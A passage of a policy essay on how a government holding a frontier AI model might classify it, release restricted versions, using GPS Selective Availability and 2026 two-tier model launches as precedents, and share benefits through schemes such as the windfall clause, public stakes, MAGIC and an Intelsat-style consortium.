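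### A classification decision and the partners' response

The transfer statutes are unlikely to force a release in court. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to act only where the law demands a specific action, and a duty to "strive" is not one. The Genesis order, by its own terms, creates no enforceable rights. Section 50404 offers the strongest basis for a lawsuit, because a fusion researcher who was refused a finished model could point to the word "shall". But it covers only models from that one programme, and a court would be unlikely to read it as requiring the release of classified material to people without clearances. On the law alone, then, the reply that one classification decision overrides the mandates is mostly right.

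Officials could not, however, classify a base model that a partner had built earlier with its own money. Classification would also force them to expel most of the users, because few university scientists have clearances and many researchers at the national laboratories are foreign citizens. The sample agreements let the government end a project when it classifies the results, but only with the team's consent.

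The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the programme's home page, listed more than $800 million in partner commitments by July. In October, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported $2.4 billion from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is about eight times the $293 million the department set aside for research teams, though companies can value their credits generously. An industry executive told Executive Gov that firms were contributing in the hope of future revenue.

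The possibility of classification changes that bargain. Let k be what a company contributes, v the commercial value it expects if the results stay open to it, and c the chance that officials classify them. Leaving aside prestige and goodwill, it joins only if

(1 − c) × v > k.

If k is $300 million and v is $500 million, both invented figures, the company stays out once it thinks the chance of classification is above 40%. A government that wants to keep the option of withholding can pay the companies as ordinary defence contractors, so that they lose nothing when the results become secret, but it then has to fund the work itself. Letting partners pay saves the government money, but it becomes less free to refuse them afterwards as those savings grow.

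Some partners also want models to be open, either on principle or because openness helps their sales. In July Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that run models, signed an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Nvidia is also one of the Genesis Mission's largest backers by reputation, and officials who planned to classify a model trained on its chips would have to negotiate with it.

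## Releasing a restricted version: GPS and the two-tier models of 2026

Officials who have reasons both to share a technology and to withhold it can release a weaker version to everyone and reserve the full one for selected users. The United States did this with GPS, its satellite navigation system, by keeping the public signal deliberately inaccurate for about nine years in the 1990s, although many users found a way around the inaccuracy well before the policy ended. AI companies began doing something similar in 2026, and the US government soon took an interest in whom they selected. GPS is the closer precedent for a state-held model because the Pentagon owned the satellites and set the terms.

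### Civilians in the design

A GPS receiver calculates its position by measuring how long radio signals take to reach it from at least four satellites. The satellites broadcast one signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one for the military.

The Pentagon planned for civilian use of GPS from the beginning. The April 1973 order that set up the programme required its designers to consider "civil user needs", according to The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*, and in 1981 the department announced a policy of civil access. Many histories nevertheless credit President Reagan with opening GPS to civilians after 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House promised civilian aircraft the use of GPS once it was working, which it expected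 in 1988.

Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, found no record of a directive that changed the programme after the disaster. Still, the promise, issued in a press statement, made it politically harder for the Pentagon to keep GPS to itself. Former officials recalled that people kept citing the promise in later disputes between agencies as the founding goal of civil use.

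### The deliberate error and how users removed it

To keep enemies from aiming weapons with the public GPS signal, the Pentagon switched on Selective Availability on 25 March 1990. It made the satellites' clock signals wobble and slightly falsified their orbital data. Military receivers had the code behind the error and could remove it. Everyone else got a position accurate to within about 100 metres 95% of the time, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, written for the announcement that ended the practice. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock error of a third of that time puts a measured distance out by 100 metres.

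Surveyors and engineers found that although they could not predict the error without the code, they could measure it from a fixed point. A station at a precisely surveyed point has a known true distance, D, from a satellite. It measures D + e, where e is the error, subtracts D, and broadcasts e to receivers in the area. A ship at distance d measures d + e and subtracts e to get d.

This technique, called differential GPS, also removed natural errors, such as those caused by the upper atmosphere. It reduced the error to between 1 and 7 metres, and by 1998 some civilians could fix their position to within 3 feet, according to Nextgov's *Found in Space* (1998). That was more accurate than the public signal would have been with no deliberate error.

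Government agencies provided some of the corrections. The Coast Guard broadcast them to ships, and the Transportation Department was building the Wide Area Augmentation System to send them to aircraft from satellites and make flying safer. The Pentagon saw that system as a threat to national security. As Weeden put it, one federal agency was running a programme to undo another's. The restriction made the Transportation Department's public duty harder to carry out, and restrictions on a state-held AI might one day do the same to a health or cybersecurity agency.

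The military also undermined the restriction by buying civilian receivers. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had only 500 demonstration receivers, according to the U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War*. The Department of War says the Army needed special Pentagon approval to buy commercial sets, and contracts for over 8,000 more followed. According to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the department bought more than 10,000 receivers of one civilian-signal type during the war. An officer told Scientific American that some troops asked their parents to mail them a receiver.

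With the deliberate error switched on, those receivers could have misplaced a tank crew by 100 metres. The Pentagon therefore set the error to zero in September 1990 and restored it on 1 July 1991. During the war, American soldiers' need for accuracy outweighed the wish to keep it from Iraq, whose forces could in principle have used the same signal.

### Galileo and the end of the degradation

By the mid-1990s, the restriction had a commercial cost. A study by the research organisation RAND warned that users from Japan to Europe were increasingly reluctant to rely on GPS and were considering rival systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*. After nearly a year of argument between agencies, the Clinton administration decided in March 1996 to end the deliberate error within ten years. The delay gave the Pentagon time to develop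 ways of denying GPS to an enemy in one region while it worked normally elsewhere. The administration also wanted the whole world to rely on GPS so that nobody would build a competitor and Washington would keep control of satellite navigation.

Clinton switched off the error on 1 May 2000, about six years before the deadline. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) reported that the expected error would fall from 100 metres to 12 metres 95% of the time, and to 6 metres half of the time. By the 95% figures, the area in which a user might be would become about 70 times smaller. More than 4 million people already owned receivers, and the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) said it was rare to "press a button and make something you already own worth more".

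Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reported theories that Clinton timed the decision to undercut Europe's planned Galileo system or help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign. It also suggested that a military study had found the deliberate error in civilian signals was no longer needed. The White House's *Statement by the President Regarding the United States’ Decision to Stop Degrading* (2000) supports the last explanation. It cited threat assessments that expected minimal impact on security and said the military had shown it could deny GPS signals regionally. Correction services had by then removed most of the advantage the Pentagon was protecting.

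If the more accurate GPS signal was meant to stop Galileo, it failed. European governments had explored joining GPS and creating an international system, but the United States had blocked both. The European Union began Galileo in 1999, and American attempts to talk it out of the project only strengthened support. The Union wanted a system it controlled, which a better American signal did not provide.

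The United States and the European Union then quarrelled over frequencies. The Union planned to put Galileo's protected signal on the same frequencies as a new American military signal, so that the United States could not jam Galileo's without jamming its own. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, wrote to several European defence ministers to ask for their help, but they did not control the project. In 2004 the two sides agreed to move the European signal and make their civilian signals work together. In 2007 the United States decided to buy its next GPS satellites without the ability to add deliberate error to civilian signals, according to its official page *Selective Availability*.

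The military signal is still encrypted. Few civilians have minded, because the public signal became good enough for almost everything they do, but that may be changing. Weeden cites a count of more than 1,500 flights a day that received false GPS signals in 2024, mostly near wars, and American export controls still restrict the sale of receivers with better protection.

### Restricted AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations but did not offer it to the public. In June it sold Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Like GPS, this arrangement had one underlying system and a deliberate limit on what most people could get from it.

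| Model | What selected users got | What the public got | Delay for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The model, from 7 April | Nothing | No public release; Fable 5 followed nine weeks later |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Mythos 5, with fewer blocks | Fable 5, with hacking help blocked | None at launch |
| GPT-5.6 | Early access, from late June | Access after the partners | A staged release |
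| GPT-6 Astra | Fuller hacking abilities, for a small group | A version that refuses advanced hacking requests | Days, for paying users |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Early access, from 30 September | Access for paying users | 13 days |

OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the administration asked it to. In September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, and built the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests.

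Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to members of its Fairwind programme, a group of governments and trusted partners. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Google vets these organisations, admits only approved teams within them, and forbids them to resell or share their access. On 13 October Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Free users of the Gemini app still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

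The delay for Argon ended by itself after two weeks, so impatient customers had little reason to campaign against it. They have more reason to campaign against the blocks on Fable and Astra, which last until somebody decides to lift them.

A delay is meant to let partners repair software before attackers get the same help. Let s be the share of vulnerable systems that the partners can fix and g the fraction of those that they fix in time. The share still exposed at release is

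1 − s × g.

If, hypothetically, the partners can fix 60% of systems but only repair half of those, 70% of all systems remain exposed. This example helps show who should be on the list of partners. A few companies maintain the software that most hospitals and banks run, so admitting those companies greatly increases the share of systems that partners can fix, while admitting one more hospital hardly changes it. The hospital may have a better claim to help with installing the repairs.

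### How government came to shape the lists

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June left federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for vetting frontier models, so the scheme was not ready when Anthropic launched Fable a week later. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a classified test of hacking ability within 60 days, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order also invited developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select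 trusted partners", and stated that it created no compulsory licensing.

The Gold Eagle programme, announced on 14 July, came from another part of the same order. The White House (2026) described it as a clearinghouse through which makers of open-source software and companies that run critical infrastructure can learn of software flaws and fix them quickly. Its sponsors include the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Officials said that Mythos and other closed models would look for the flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*. An outsider could therefore benefit from a restricted model without using it. But nothing in the announcement suggested that Gold Eagle could force a company to fix anything, and it left out which agency would run the programme day to day, as The Next Web's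 *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* pointed out.

Three days later a CNBC report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), claimed that the administration had begun deciding who got new models. One unnamed person said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for each partner in their partner programmes, and another, described as familiar with the matter, said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of this. A White House official denied the claim, saying that any testing or meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

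The official's account fits the text of the order. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also treats Gold Eagle and the early-access scheme as separate, so CNBC's source may have confused the two. But the administration's conduct fits CNBC's account better. By mid-July it had blocked an expansion of Anthropic's partner list, shut down Fable and Mythos for 18 days, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. After that, a company would probably ask before adding a partner, even if no rule required it. TechTarget (2026) also questioned whether review would really be voluntary for firms that sell to the government.

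The administration finished the testing framework on 1 August but did not publish it. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration showed it to selected companies and left out most smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published, and CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that it was still secret.

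At the end of that month the White House turned to the voluntary accord on internal controls and audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards letting companies police themselves. The lists remained in use after the accord. Google launched Argon the day after the signing and gave it to governments and trusted partners first.

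### Where the compromise breaks

People can sometimes get round the safeguards on a public version, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable. Developers can respond by training new safeguards, but each one tends to block more harmless requests too, which makes the public version worse for honest users. The Pentagon could not fix GPS in a similar way, because anyone could still measure the public signal's error however the Pentagon changed the code.

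Other suppliers can also make a restriction pointless. On 17 July, 38 days after Fable's launch, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and beaten them on at least one independent test. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded, "This is how you lose the AI race". The tests measured general ability, so Kimi K3 matched the version the public already had, and the report gives no evidence that it matched Mythos at hacking. A government that sells a restricted model will still face Sacks's argument whenever a foreign competitor catches up with it, and the obvious way to stay ahead is to lift a restriction.

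Firms left off a list have good reason to lobby for a place. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Members can fix their products before rivals can, and may learn what the next public model will do. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warned companies that the government might ask for sensitive information and continuing cooperation in return. Members also benefit from keeping competitors out, so a list can create defenders of withholding as well as critics.

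Officials find it much easier to add one more company than to decide on a public release, and each addition looks harmless. Anthropic's list grew from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in early June. If it had kept quadrupling every two months, it would have passed 10,000 by December. The June order interrupted that growth, but a government running its own list would have to decide for itself to stop.

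Secret criteria make those reasons hard to defend. A bank that officials reject cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked a friend in the administration, and the officials cannot prove that they applied the same standard to its competitor. Adam Thierer's warning that politics would decide who benefits applies here even though no company's weights have been transferred. The reporting does not show that anyone got a place through political favour, but outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on questions they had seen, but this does not justify hiding the conditions for membership.

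A restricted version also reminds some users of what they are missing. A security engineer whose request Fable blocks knows that Mythos users get more. Most other customers probably have no reason to ask for Mythos, because Fable does what they want. Demand for Mythos was already strong in April and May, when the public had no version, so Fable cannot have created it.

### How long it has held

The inaccurate GPS signal lasted about nine years, although corrections were available for much of that time. The corrections required extra equipment, which a shipping company would buy but most hikers would not. The restriction therefore still limited ordinary users after determined users could get around it, so it was of little use against a hostile army.

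The record for AI is much shorter. Anthropic apparently still had no Mythos model on general sale in early December, eight months after the first announcement. Open models trail the best closed models by half that time on average, though the lag may be longer for rare hacking skills. The public had Fable for most of those eight months, and the loudest requests for more came from security professionals and allied governments, not ordinary subscribers. Anthropic could meet some of these requests by adding names to the access list.

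The GPS restriction was much broader. Almost everyone who used the signal, including pilots, farmers and the Army, wanted it to be more accurate, whereas few people need help breaking into computers. A restriction on advanced biology would probably fall between the two, since doctors, drug companies and patients' groups would all have a stake in what it blocked.

A government would also have to pay to run the public version of its model. A satellite's broadcast costs the same however many people listen, and the administration asked for only $0.5 billion to maintain and modernise GPS for the whole world in 2001. A hosted model uses computing power for every answer. If 100 million people each received 10,000 tokens a day (a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one), the total would be $10 million a day, or about $3.7 billion a year, at Argon's introductory price of $10 per million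 output tokens, reported in Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

Google's price is not its cost, and a government might spend more or less than Google to run the service. But the total cost would rise with each new user, and officials would be tempted to cover it by charging fees. The Pentagon considered fees for GPS more than once, but the idea failed because they would have discouraged use and encouraged rival systems. If a government charged for its AI, its paying customers would bring back some of the commercial pressure that state ownership was supposed to remove.

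## Sharing the benefits while keeping the model

A government that thought even a restricted version too dangerous to release could keep the model's weights and share what the model produces. Other people would get money, medicines or answers from a service the government runs. Writers on AI governance call this benefit sharing and have proposed several schemes for it since 2019. Most of these schemes were designed for private developers, so a government would have to adapt them to its own model.

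Income is the hardest benefit to share while withholding the model. A company's model earns money from customers, but a fully withheld model has no customers. The state could share what it saves by using the model in government offices, or the licence fees on a drug that government scientists found with it. Raising enough to matter to a whole population would probably require selling use of the model, which is a form of release.

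### A promise to give away profits

The oldest of these schemes leaves the model entirely with its developer. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any future profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. The money would go to humanity in general, and particularly to people the technology had harmed, such as workers who had lost their jobs to it.

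The rate rises with profit, as in an income tax, but the brackets depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of it, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes, in trillions,

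0.01 × (2.68 − 0.268) + 0.20 × (5 − 2.68) ≈ 0.488,

or $488 billion a year. Divided among the roughly 10 billion people who may be alive by then, that is about $49 each.

Companies would owe very little under the clause before then. The world now produces about $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed about $120 billion. One that made $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year, would owe about $11 billion, or a little over a dollar per person. O'Keefe and his co-authors kept the early rates low so that companies that signed could still compete with those that did not. They estimated that a firm with a 1% chance of such profits would take on an expected cost of $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

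They expected American courts to accept the promise, because judges look at what a donation was likely to cost when directors approved it. They were less sure that it could be enforced, and worried that companies would avoid paying through contractual loopholes or creative accounting. They also conceded that ordinary taxes might be better overall. But the clause needs only the companies' consent, and its money can cross borders.

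A government with its own model could share the proceeds without asking any company, but it would have to persuade its voters to send money abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025).

### Shares in the companies

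Another way to spread the income is to let people own part of the developer. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more companies that sell shares to people and governments worldwide. Each company would control its model and decide what to sell. The host government could still block an unsafe product, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Investors would receive profits in proportion to their holdings, but the shares carrying most of the votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI.

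Bostrom intended this partly as an argument against a government project. If the United States nationalised AI, about 96% of the world's people would own none of it. Even if all Americans had equal stakes, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. He estimated that the figure for world share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92, so open investment would be slightly more equal. The comparison will not impress most American voters, though, because a poor American would get an equal stake under nationalisation and next to nothing under open investment. Americans also elect the government that would have to choose.

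Several Americans proposed a domestic version in 2026. President Trump talked about the government taking equity stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly proposed a public stake of 5%, far less than the half that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. At the higher figure,

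0.05 × $1.4 trillion = $70 billion,

which is about $206 for each of 340 million residents. At the March valuation it would have been $125. The government could pay this only once, by selling the shares, and a sale that large would probably push the price down.

If the government kept the shares, residents would get a yearly payment instead. A company that paid out 4% of its value in a year would send $2.8 billion to a government with a 5% stake, or about $8 per resident. Sanders's 50% stake would yield about $82 per resident from the same company, and more if the other companies paid too. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2024 it paid them $1,702 each.

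A 5% stake also brings little influence. In August 2025 the US government took almost 10% of the chip maker Intel in return for money it had already awarded the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. With a stake of half the company, whoever votes the shares could largely decide which models the company releases.

Public ownership might increase the pressure for release, because voters whose payments depend on AI sales have a reason to want more sales. Alaska's fund avoids the worst of this problem by investing in many industries, so the dividend does not rise with each barrel of oil. A government that wanted to hold a model back could do the same by gradually selling its AI shares to buy shares in other industries.

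### Cures, subsidies and hosted access

Voters who want a treatment would rather have the drug than $206. Dennis and colleagues sorted benefit sharing into three kinds: sharing the resources needed to build AI, such as chips and trained people; sharing access to finished systems; and sharing money. Access includes open weights as well as subscriptions, so part of what they call benefit sharing is releasing the model.

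Price is one obstacle to access. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, more than a fifth of average income in the world's poorest countries. Developers could charge less there, but customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise access. From January 2020 to September 2023, the Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. Another obstacle is that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommended starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow tools for health, farming and schools, which carry less risk than a general model.

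An international body could distribute the benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build AI systems for people the market serves badly, with money from member states and development programmes. If it bought the systems, the developers would still control the models, and the Collaborative would have to accept their terms.

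In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) made such help part of a bargain between states, modelled loosely on Atoms for Peace and the nuclear treaties that followed. Members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep outsiders from undercutting either commitment. The countries that gained most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of models, computing power reserved for them, help with adapting models to local needs, training and cash. Inspectors and fellow members would check compliance, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software.

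O'Keefe warned that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep what it had been given. Sharing chips or weights is therefore risky. Hosted access and regular payments are safer because the supplier can stop them. He also thought the scheme would work best if private companies did most of the development, since states might regulate their own projects less strictly. A government that holds its own model has to enforce the safety rules on itself, and would be tempted to break them.

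Physical products can also run short. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, whose factories COVAX relied on, stopped exports in spring 2021 when infections surged at home. A drug formula costs almost nothing to copy, but hosted AI runs on scarce chips. In a shortage, officials would be under heavy pressure to serve their own hospitals and companies first.

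### Joint projects and the record of Intelsat

Some designs give other countries a part in running the project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive one, in which a single heavily guarded facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully build advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies stop every other training run above 10^24 operations, and would refuse advanced chips to countries that stayed out. MAGIC would begin with narrow scientific systems and build general-purpose ones later, if at all. Its first products might therefore be medical discoveries, which members would share once the staff had checked that they were safe.

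Any state could join the ban, but only selected researchers would do the most advanced work, and MAGIC would vet their findings before sharing them even with members. Hausenloy and colleagues called for equitable sharing but gave no formula, and they set aside the question of whether governments would agree. Agreement has become harder to reach since they wrote. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as much computation to train as their limit allows, so adopting the limit now would stop companies from replacing products that hundreds of millions of people use.

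Intelsat, by contrast, did go into operation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes the satellite consortium as a pattern for an AI project because it was an international venture in a commercially and strategically important technology. The US government wanted a success in space that would impress developing countries, and it wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from building a private system that served only rich ones. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962, and two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed Intelsat's interim agreement. COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed to build the satellites.

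Members put in capital and paid for the service. In return they got a share of the earnings, free access to the system's inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. Each country's votes depended on its expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. For important decisions it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States could win with the votes of its three non-European allies.

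Intelsat's satellites reached every inhabited continent by 1969. The interim agreement had promised a permanent agreement that any country in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could join. When the permanent agreement took effect in 1973, the United States accepted a 40% cap on its votes. COMSAT also gave up management in 1979, after a transition. Because Intelsat could not charge different prices in different places, competition in rich countries lowered prices in poor ones too. Rich members lost interest as cables and rival satellites spread, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

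Intelsat shared more than income, but the United States kept the parts it considered dangerous. Only the United States had rockets that could launch the satellites, its military ran separate systems, and export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from them. That division would be harder to make in an AI project. Forethought suggested giving a few founding members full access to the technology and others a more limited version, but every founder with a copy of the weights would be another place from which they could leak. It left the rules for benefit sharing and enforcement for later work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* later made a concrete proposal, and attributed most of its value to a monopoly on building AGI and to limits that stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship.

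### What each design gives to whom

Firms, voters, allies and agencies want different things from a state-held model, and no design gives all four what they ask for.

| Design | Firms, which want use | Voters, who want cures and income | Allies, which want security and assured supply | Agencies, which want capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Nothing new | Income, after enormous profits | Some money, no supply | Nothing new |
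| Public stake in AI companies | Nothing new | A small payment, larger under Sanders's plan | Nothing | Little, unless the stake brings control |
| Open global investment | Whatever the company sells | Profits for those who can buy shares, and tax revenue | Shares and votes, though the host can still block sales | What they can buy, with no right to take over the company |
| Chips for Peace | Use of models that pass safety rules | Subsidised services or cash, mainly in poorer member states | Hosted access, which ends on expulsion | Limits on their own projects, if states obey |
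| MAGIC | Narrow systems, and general ones perhaps later | Medical discoveries | Protection from rival projects, but no model of their own | No national frontier models |
| Project like Intelsat | Contracts and a paid service | Cheaper services, and earnings through the treasury | Votes, and technical access for founders | Unsettled for military uses |

These schemes help voters most, because a cure or a payment is useful even to people who have never used the model. They help firms least. A bank that wants to search its own software for flaws has to use the model or find someone trusted to use it on its behalf, as Gold Eagle offers to do. The schemes that help firms most all involve some form of access, so a government that adopted one would still have to decide who gets it.

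Agencies already have the model, so they would lose something under the stricter international designs. MAGIC would have members stop building their own frontier systems, and defence ministries would probably resist that even if health ministries liked the terms.

Allies get security from a scheme that stops dangerous projects elsewhere, but hosted access alone does not guarantee that they can keep using the model. Bostrom suggested that a company could put some of its data centres abroad, so that another government could seize them if Washington broke its word. He also imagined a lock that would let a set number of parties, say three out of five, jointly switch off AI hardware. Nobody has shown that such a lock would withstand an attack by a determined state, and data centres in more countries would give thieves more places to try to steal the model.

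### Whether a government would keep its word

Promises about future technology are easy to make. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the first backers, and promised everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, when large returns looked more likely, it removed the cap in a reorganisation that left the non-profit with formal control and about a quarter of the shares. The promise thus shrank from everything above the cap to a fixed share. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the company, had to bargain for the other terms when they reviewed the plan.

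Governments have done much the same. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treated deep-seabed minerals as the common heritage of mankind and required mining companies to share technology with an international enterprise, although nobody had yet mined there commercially. The United States refused to sign, and other industrial countries held back until a 1994 agreement removed the duty to transfer technology. The United States has still not ratified the convention. Foreign aid can disappear even faster. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, and cancelled most of its programmes.

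Intelsat shows that a government can keep such a promise even when it expects to lose influence by doing so, as the United States did when it accepted the permanent agreement. But the United States still needed the other members, who controlled radio frequencies and the ground stations in their own territory. Without them, its satellites could have connected few people.

The difference between these cases can be put in an inequality. Let G be the yearly value of the model to the government that holds it, s the share it has promised to others, and L what it would lose each year by breaking the promise. Leaving aside principle, it keeps the promise if

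L > s × G.

Suppose the model is worth $200 billion a year, the promised share is 5%, and partners could do $50 billion of damage, perhaps by withholding the machines that make advanced chips. The government pays because the $10 billion share is less than the damage. If the model's value then rises to $2 trillion, the share rises to $100 billion and breaking the promise becomes cheaper. The damage partners could do may also fall, because a country with a very capable AI might learn to make the machines itself. The promise is therefore least reliable when the benefits are largest, and the windfall clause makes this worse by raising the rate as profits grow.

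Wealth could also make a government more willing to share, since a vastly richer government would miss $100 billion less. Forethought similarly argued that agreement is easier to reach when even a small fraction of the gains is worth an enormous amount. That argument assumes the government still cares what its partners think. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a more extreme case, in which the first project to build AI far beyond human ability could automate nearly the whole economy and disarm other countries' militaries without bloodshed. Such a project might choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. The scenario is speculative, and a state holding a model like Mythos has nothing close to that power.

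A government can make its promise more credible by paying early. Under the windfall clause, companies would pay small sums before they reach the highest brackets, partly to test the arrangement. A state that had just finished a model could likewise publish a few medical results and pay into a fund controlled by a separate board. Each year of payments creates more people who would object if they stopped. Alaska's governor, for example, was sued after he cut the oil dividend by about half in 2016. Foreign recipients can't vote against a government that stops paying, so they would do better to receive assets up front.

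### Money for people who want power

Even a reliable payment would not satisfy everyone who asks for the model, because some want the capabilities it would give them. Britain wanted its own bomb rather than a share of the benefits of America's, and Europeans built Galileo even though the American GPS signal was free. A finance minister might welcome a share of AI profits while the defence minister in the same government asks for the model's weights.

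Dennis and colleagues also warned that a country might come to depend on a foreign model for its public services and then find that the supplier would cut it off unless it changed some unrelated policy. Cash carries less of this risk than hosted access because a government can save it or spend it on something else. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) stressed how much the rivalry between the United States and China shapes the spread of AI's benefits. A recipient with offers from both can ask for better terms, and a country that has received one side's money may still take the other side's model.

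The same objection arises at home. A payment of $206 does nothing for a software company whose competitor is on the list of trusted partners, or for a citizen who fears what officials could do with a model that nobody else may examine. Votes, inspections and a say over who gets access come closer to addressing these concerns, and Intelsat gave its members votes. But a government would find such powers harder to give away than money, because it would then need other people's permission to use its own model.
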